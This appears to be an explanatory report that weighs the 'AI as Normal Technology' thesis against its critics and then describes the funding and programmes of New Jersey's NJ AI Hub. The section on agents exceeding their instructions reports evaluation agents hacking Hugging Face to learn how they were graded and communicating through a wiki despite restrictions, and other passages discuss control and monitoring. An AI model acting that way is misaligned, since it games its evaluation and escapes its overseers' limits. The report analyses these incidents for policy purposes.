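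Narayanan uses radiology as a case study in his slides. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The profession is instead projected to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that radiologists' superiority to AI at any particular skill does not seem to be the reason, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a growing share of work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking what they did.

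If an AI system's power depends partly on its surroundings, people can control it partly through those surroundings. Narayanan told the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork that the environment is "something that we control", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). A company can audit a system before use, monitor it while it runs and give it access only to what a task requires. The essay gives the example of phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse many innocent requests, because the text alone can look harmless. Email filters and secure browsers stop the attack at the recipient's end, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

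### Resilience or restriction?

This view of control leads Narayanan and Kapoor to prefer a policy of resilience, which limits the damage from failures and speeds recovery, to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but not this one. He thought that AI's risks were unusual because even developers do not know in advance what a model will be able to do, and that this could justify government restrictions on what companies release.

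Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), concedes that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. The case for resilience depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their newsletter that nuclear nonproliferation worked, to the extent it did, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months. They do not reject every restriction. Well-run testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that will not keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long.

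This is most convincing for computer security, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. It is less convincing for biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published online in 2026, calls engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, and notes that AI could cause such a catastrophe without acting on its own, by making the work easier for someone else. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, so a few months of restricted access could be more valuable in biology than Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

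### AI that speeds up its own development

The essay's best-known opponent is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects such a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. If it does, the group argues, most claims about what AI cannot do will stop mattering.

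The essay had predicted that automation of AI research would increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that a smooth increase can still be very fast. It also disputes the lesson drawn from the two decades spent developing self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the long development time may only reflect how much data current AI needs, and future AI may need less.

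Narayanan and Kapoor answered the general point in their September 2025 restatement, writing that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, and that this remains true even if AI learns to improve itself. Many limits on a system's power lie outside it, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world experiments, so the system cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

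This answer is weakest when applied to AI companies. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but a company that builds one can use it for AI research the same day, with few regulators or customers in the way, so the gap between development and deployment almost disappears. The AI Futures Project makes this argument and names governments and the military as the other adopters that matter most. The two sides later wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They still expect a shortage of real-world data to hold self-improvement back.

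Recent measurements make the concession more important. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

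These figures count against the essay's suggestion that conformity among researchers might be slowing progress in AI methods. They are much weaker evidence about diffusion, because METR tests models and not the organisations that use them. They also don't settle whether AI can take over research entirely, because the agents in the CRUX experiment failed on judgement, not engineering, and tasks with checkable answers may not reveal that kind of failure. Forecasters remain divided. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a better than even chance that an explosion in capability will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while another researcher, Ege Erdil, puts the chance at about 20%.

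### Fast adoption and slow change at work

The AI Futures Project also thinks the essay focuses on the wrong users, and cites one survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Hospitals had to buy the old sepsis tools, install them and train staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. If the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads, cautious institutions will not slow it much.

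Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, a faster start than the personal computer made, but that most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They added that the two are hard to compare because a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones would be fairer comparisons, and that a survey of adults misses companies running AI through their own software. Both criticisms of the comparison are reasonable, but neither shows that work has changed much. The doctors' survey has a similar problem, because someone who consults a chatbot once a month and someone who uses it for every patient can both count as users.

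Employment is a better measure of how far work has changed, and the 2026 data is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI*, the Banque de France (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no visible drop in total employment. In *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics (2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

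The lack of mass unemployment fits the essay, but a gap of 19% for young workers fits less well, because it has appeared early in a change that should take decades. Both camps expected an ordinary job market in 2026, so the data don't show which is right. In the joint statement, the AI 2027 team agrees that AI will behave as a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

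### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. Such incidents complicate the view that AI is a tool under human control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay of over 13,000 words that they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

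Many safety researchers see the incidents as a crisis of alignment, but Narayanan and Kapoor have never relied on alignment alone. The 2025 joint statement advises treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, limiting its power accordingly and building controls that would work even if alignment failed. Under that advice, an agent under test should not have been able to reach Hugging Face, whatever it was trying to do.

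This diagnosis is sound, but the essay also predicted that poorly controlled AI would be too prone to error to make business sense, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues in response that competing companies have reason to accept errors if this lets them move faster, and that armed forces already use AI widely. OpenAI has as much expertise as any company in the world and still failed to contain its agents, which supports the critics on this point. Even where good controls exist, companies may not apply them in time.

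The AI Futures Project's objection goes further. It accepts auditing and monitoring for systems near human level, but expects these controls to fail against a much more capable opponent, as ordinary computer security would fail against a determined intelligence service. The 2026 incidents cannot resolve this disagreement about future systems, because current agents got past only weak barriers, which does not show that strong ones would fail.

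### Testing a prediction

Critics also complain that the thesis is so broad that almost no outcome could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly invite this criticism by calling the core of the thesis "a very weak claim" in their restatement. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to progress gradually, over a few decades, to something very like human-level AI. If the thesis allows for that, it is hard to see what "normal" rules out.

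In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. Their view cannot pass that test until about 2035. The statement also includes shorter-term forecasts, and one that both sides made has already proved too cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the time *AI is Not Normal Technology* appeared in 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

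"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. Its reasoning was that such events involve a lot of chance, and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The AI Futures Project agreed that the example was well chosen but saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level, given how much the best human forecasters had improved since the 1980s.

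In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but 20 points a year earlier.

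The prediction has not failed yet. Winning an open contest takes some luck and is easier than beating a team of professionals, and the professionals have not lost. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was premature in saying that the forecasting claim was already being falsified. Its evidence was a projection that AI would draw level by mid-2027, which turned out to be too slow. A long tie, with the bots stuck at the level of good human teams, would best support Narayanan and Kapoor. Two close rounds are consistent with that, but also with the bots being about to pull ahead, which seems more likely after such rapid improvement.

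The essay made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people were in one-on-one debates. The study does not quite test the prediction, because the listener loses nothing by changing an opinion in a debate. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which are far more serious but do not show that AI is better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

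### Does "normal" mean inevitable?

Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, objects from the opposite direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She thinks the essay grants AI too much. In her view AI still does not work as advertised, so she asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suspects that people have grown used to the deception. She argues that calling a technology normal places it in a story of one-way progress in which the public's only role is to adapt. She draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped automation in American factories after the Second World War.

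This criticism is partly mistaken. The book and the essay are mostly about different kinds of AI, so "snake oil" and "normal" do not contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

Watters has a stronger case about the argument's implications. Narayanan's slides advise governments to promote diffusion, and the joint statement calls the spread of AI through the economy "generally good", though it warns against forcing AI into everything as fast as possible. Neither offers much to a school that would rather not use AI. The 2024 book would be more useful to such a school, at least if the school were being offered a product that claimed to predict which students will fail.

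## The NJ AI Hub: money, programmes and results so far

On 18 December 2023 Phil Murphy, then governor of New Jersey, and Christopher Eisgruber, Princeton's president, announced plans for what became the NJ AI Hub. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority (NJEDA), the state agency that later co-founded the hub, put up $250,000 for planning, as ROI-NJ reported in *EDA to support AI hub in Princeton with $250K* (2024). In April 2024 the agency and the university asked for outside advice on how to run the hub and held their first AI summit, according to NJEDA (2024).

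Microsoft and CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out computing power for AI, joined the Hub as founders on 27 January 2025. The Hub opened on 27 March in space that Princeton provides on Alexander Road in West Windsor. In May it named Liat Krawczyk its first executive director. Gilpin reports in *Innovation, Collaboration Top Priorities In Development of Princeton AI Hub* that Krawczyk had previously worked at the US Department of Commerce, where she helped to establish a $300 million workforce strategy for the semiconductor industry.

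### Ownership and control

The Hub is a limited liability company, and its four founders agreed to fund it for five years. The table shows what each promised, according to NJEDA's *Agenda for Board Meeting of the Authority April 9, 2025* (2025).

| Founder | Cash | In kind | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJEDA | $15 million | None | 40% |
| Princeton University | None | $7.5 million | 20% |
| Microsoft | $2.5 million | $5 million | 20% |
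| CoreWeave | $7.5 million | None | 20% |
| Total | $25 million | $12.5 million | 100% |

The state therefore supplies 40% of the total but 60% of the cash. Princeton's share is $5.3 million to fit out the building, $1.2 million for rent and upkeep, and $1 million for salaries, including the executive director's. Microsoft's in-kind contribution includes $500,000 for staff at the Hub over five years, roughly enough for one person, and another $500,000 for mentoring and training. The staff memo to NJEDA's board does not break down the other $4 million. The company has to verify the cost of services that a founder provides in kind, a sensible rule because their value is easy to overstate.

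The four founders and the executive director are the company's managers. They approve its budget each year and choose the measures they will judge it by. NJEDA does not have a majority of either the ownership or the seats. Princeton probably has more day-to-day influence than its 20% share alone would give it, since it provides the building and helps to pay the director, who reports to one of its vice presidents. Two of the other founders also had personal links to Princeton when the Hub opened. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was a trustee, and Corey Sanders, a senior CoreWeave executive, was a visiting lecturer in computer science, according to Princeton University's *Founding partners unveil NJ AI Hub as center for innovation*.

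Neither CITP nor PLI is a party to the agreement. The memo mentions CITP only as one of Princeton's strengths and does not name PLI. This separation helps CITP stay independent of technology companies, but it also means that the Princeton researchers who specialise in testing AI have no formal role in judging the products the Hub promotes, which seems a missed opportunity.

The founders want the Hub to support itself after five years. Large sponsors would make multi-year commitments, and corporate members would mentor start-ups, share data and take on interns. Community groups and educational partners would pay nothing. The company must keep reporting for three years after the funding period ends.

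### How much money there is

Officials most often quoted a figure of "over $72 million". In January 2025, NJEDA's *Governor Murphy and Princeton University President Eisgruber Announce Microsoft and CoreWeave* (2025) gave this as the total the four founders expected to invest, including up to $25 million from NJEDA that was explicitly non-binding. When the hub opened in March, NJEDA's *Governor Murphy, Princeton University, Microsoft & CoreWeave Cut Ribbon* (2025) used firmer wording, saying the founders "will invest" the money. The university called it a pledge, although NJEDA's board had not yet voted on the state's part.

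| Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Over $72 million | All founders' support for the Hub | Expected, January 2025 |
| Up to $25 million | NJEDA's part of the $72 million | Non-binding, January 2025 |
| $15 million | NJEDA's investment in the Hub company | Approved by the board, April 2025 |
| $22.5 million | The other founders' contributions to the company | Promised in the operating agreement, more than half of it in kind |
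| $10 million | NJEDA's half of a fund for start-ups | Approved by the board, December 2025 |
| $10 million | The other half, from CoreWeave and affiliated investors | Announced, December 2025 |
| $3.8 million | A grant to run a contest, the AI Challenge | Awarded, December 2025 |

Most, if not all, of the $20 million start-up fund is part of the $72 million, so the two figures should not be added together. According to the January 2025 announcement, NJEDA's $25 million would cover both the Hub and a planned venture fund, and some of CoreWeave's money would also go to the fund. The board later approved sums of $15 million and $10 million, which together match the $25 million announced and are the most that NJEDA's rules allow for a single project of this kind. The only money in the fund that may not be part of the $72 million is from CoreWeave's affiliated investors, who were not among the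 founders.

Even with the whole fund included, the identified commitments come to $57.5 million, which leaves at least $14.5 million of the original total unexplained. Some of it may be computing credits, which Microsoft and CoreWeave can offer to the Hub and its start-ups. The agreement treats these credits as extra contributions that need separate approval. They would be useful, but they cost a company less than their face value because they are for use of its own computers.

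NJEDA's board set up a separate AI Challenge grant in March 2025 with money the agency had received for that purpose. The organisation running the contest passes some of the grant on to the winners, who will develop software for problems that New Jersey residents, researchers and companies identify.

The announcements report only commitments, so it is much harder to establish how much has been spent than how much was approved. The founders pay their cash contributions quarterly over five years. If NJEDA's payments are equal, each is $750,000, and most of its $15 million has not yet reached the Hub.

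### From application to investment

An accelerator is a short programme that gives young companies mentors, investors and customers. The Hub chose Plug and Play, a Californian company that runs more than 100 accelerators a year, to operate its own. Princeton University's *NJ AI Hub selects Plug and Play* describes workshops, introductions and help with business models for start-ups at any stage. Under the plan in the board memo, the operator and the Hub's staff would ask large New Jersey companies which industries each group of start-ups should serve.

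The accelerator started in March 2026, and the Hub announced its first 14 companies in April. The 12-week programme included weekly workshops, introductions to large companies and "reverse pitches", in which a large company describes a problem and start-ups propose ways to solve it. The Daily Princetonian's *NJ AI Hub marks first anniversary with inaugural startup cohort* (2026) adds that it helps companies test their technology. The Hub also held an expo in New Brunswick where founders could meet investors, according to its invitation.

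Most of the 14 came from New Jersey or New York, according to Fazelpoor (2026), in *NJ AI Hub Accelerator selects 14 startups for first cohort*, and most sell software to other businesses:

- DataRightsAI, Intelizen and TextMine analyse contracts and other documents.
- SecuraAI and Thalus help companies to manage the risks of AI and comply with regulations, and Rena Labs lets them share private data securely.
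- Chorah Labs automates regulatory and manufacturing work for drug companies.
- Hydronos Labs assesses climate and weather risks, and Tailorbird estimates construction costs.
- Edara guides technicians, Nexerios finds uses for idle assets, and Parable tracks how organisations spend their time.
- Lyzr provides software for building AI agents, and Nodes automates recruitment.

These are mostly modest products for particular industries, and several suit the state's strengths in drugs and finance. A few are in areas, such as recruitment, where Princeton's researchers would advise caution. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise predictive AI, whose customers include employers, though Fazelpoor's short description of Nodes does not show whether it tries to predict how well a candidate will do the job.

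A place in the accelerator does not guarantee funding. The board memo mentioned only the possibility of "a small amount of early funding", and the $20 million fund came later. NJEDA's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) record that the board approved the state's $10 million half on 15 December, with nine votes in favour and one member recused. The money seems to be going into an existing state fund, managed by Plug and Play, that had previously backed financial and insurance technology. A draft agreement in NJEDA's *Agenda for Board Meeting of the Authority December 15, 2025* (2025) raises the agency's commitment to that fund from $10 million to $25.5 million. The $15.5 million increase equals the $10 million for AI plus the $5.5 million that the board approved the same day for medical technology and maternal health.

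Under the draft, a start-up can qualify by graduating from the accelerator or, if it works in AI, through another connection to the programme, such as mentoring its companies or attending its events. It must also have its main operations in New Jersey, a condition it can meet in any of five ways, including having at least half of its employees live in the state. A ten-person company with an office in Manhattan would meet this condition if five of its staff commuted from New Jersey. The state would collect less from such a company than from one with offices in Newark, but the rule suits the way people work around New York.

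The fund buys shares, or rights that can turn into shares, so the state could make a profit, but it will take time to find out whether it does. The draft would extend the fund's life to 12 years, until about 2036, and includes a warning that gains are not guaranteed.

Plug and Play runs the accelerator, manages the fund and administers the AI Challenge, so a founder who impresses its staff could get training, investment and a state-funded pilot through one company. This is convenient for founders and saves the state from hiring three organisations. But a start-up that Plug and Play wrongly rejects has few other ways into the Hub's programmes, and as the fund's manager, Plug and Play will have a financial interest in some of the companies its accelerator promotes.

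By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a second group of start-ups, although Plug and Play was supposed to run several groups a year. There was also no public sign of an investment in any of the first 14 companies or a count of jobs created. It is too early to call this a failure, because the first companies finished only a few months ago and investors often take longer than that. NJEDA's draft agreement for the medical centres requires quarterly figures on jobs, on companies that moved to the state and, from the third year, on companies that failed. It also requires data on how many companies are still operating after three, five and ten years. Publishing similar figures for the Hub would be far more informative than reporting the number of companies it admits.

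### Training in libraries and colleges

The Hub's other main programmes are for people who will use AI at work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's benefits depend on how well it spreads through the economy, these programmes could matter more than the start-ups.

Microsoft contributes TechSpark, a programme that supports digital skills and local organisations. According to official announcements, it has trained 65,000 people and created 4,500 jobs since 2017, but these national totals predate its arrival in New Jersey, so they are not results of the Hub. Microsoft has also chosen the Hub as one of two sites worldwide to host Discovery, a platform of AI agents for scientific research. This could give local researchers tools that few others have, though no scientific discovery from the site has been announced.

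*New Jersey AI Hub Marks First Year with New Library, Workforce Initiatives* (Hersh) describes several more projects that the Hub announced on 17 June 2026. A pilot network of public libraries will teach residents how to use AI, for example to look for a job or run a small business. With an association of employment and training organisations, the Hub will ask employers in selected counties which AI skills they need. That seems wise, since training programmes often have to guess. A partnership called AI Ready NJ will train teachers and develop courses at the state's 18 community colleges. It also plans short paid projects in which teams of students work on real business problems.

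These programmes are too new to have results, but the Hub has completed one useful piece of work, a catalogue of more than 200 AI projects at 36 colleges and universities in the state. It could save a lot of time for companies looking for research partners and colleges checking whether a neighbour already teaches a subject, though it cannot show which projects are good.

### Tax credits and a supercomputer

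The Hub is a small part of what New Jersey spends on AI. In July 2024 Murphy signed a law creating tax credits for AI businesses and large AI data centres. According to NJEDA's *Next New Jersey Program*, companies can transfer the credits, so a company that owes too little tax to use them can sell them. NJEDA opened applications in June 2025. It also gives teams of AI entrepreneurs up to $400,000 to replace their income while they start a company, along with two years of mentoring led by Princeton (NJEDA, 2025). In November 2025 NJEDA's board chose five teams and turned down seven.

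Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, announced a larger project on 20 October 2026. The New Jersey Supercomputer Initiative will build a shared machine for researchers, students and businesses, costing more than $125 million. Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Melody are giving $75 million. The state is contributing $25 million through NJEDA. SHI International, a New Jersey technology company, is investing another $25 million and will run the machine in its existing buildings. Princeton and seven other research institutions are taking part, and all eight plan to contribute each year. According to Newsroom America's *Sherrill Launches $125 Million New Jersey Supercomputer Initiative* (2026), the state expects the machine to double the combined supercomputing capacity of New Jersey's research universities.

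An independent nonprofit, not the Hub, will run the initiative from 2027. The projects under review for its first year include flood modelling, cancer detection and the safety of language models. The machine would meet part of the need that Princeton's researchers described when they asked the federal government to pay for more university computing.

### What the critics object to

In *The billionaire bargain behind New Jersey's AI push* (2026), Tittel accepts that scientists should have advanced computers, but objects to taxpayers helping to pay for the infrastructure of an industry whose leading companies are already very rich. He points out that Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year. He also argues that the state promotes AI as a way to study floods and other environmental problems while encouraging data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and make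 those problems worse. He adds that families are struggling with rising utility bills.

The comparison with Nvidia is a little unfair. Private donors and companies are paying most of the supercomputer's cost, and the state's $25 million is for a machine that universities and colleges will share. Some of that money may still go to Nvidia if the machine uses its chips. Tittel has a better case against subsidies for commercial data centres, which serve private customers and need a great deal of power. It is harder to say how much they add to household bills in New Jersey, because the state shares a regional grid with Virginia, which has far more data centres. Prices could rise even if New Jersey built none.

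The state has responded to concerns about energy by saying that the supercomputer initiative will bring new clean power onto the grid, in keeping with Sherrill's promises on affordability. The October announcement did not specify how much power or when, and the promise does not cover the commercial data centres that worry Tittel most. Officials defend the subsidies by arguing that public money attracts private investment and creates jobs. The matching contributions support the claim about investment, but it is too early to test the claim about jobs.

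Tittel's complaints about electricity and the environment do not really apply to the Hub, which consists of workspace and training programmes. His complaint about subsidies does, because the state is providing most of the Hub's cash and two of its partners are large technology companies. It applies most closely to CoreWeave. On 12 November 2025 NJEDA's board approved a tax credit for the company under the AI programme, and a month later CoreWeave and its affiliated investors agreed to match the state's $10 million for start-ups. Nothing suggests that one was a condition of the other. The minutes of the November meeting do not give the credit's value, so they do not show whether CoreWeave is putting more into New Jersey's AI programmes than it is getting out.
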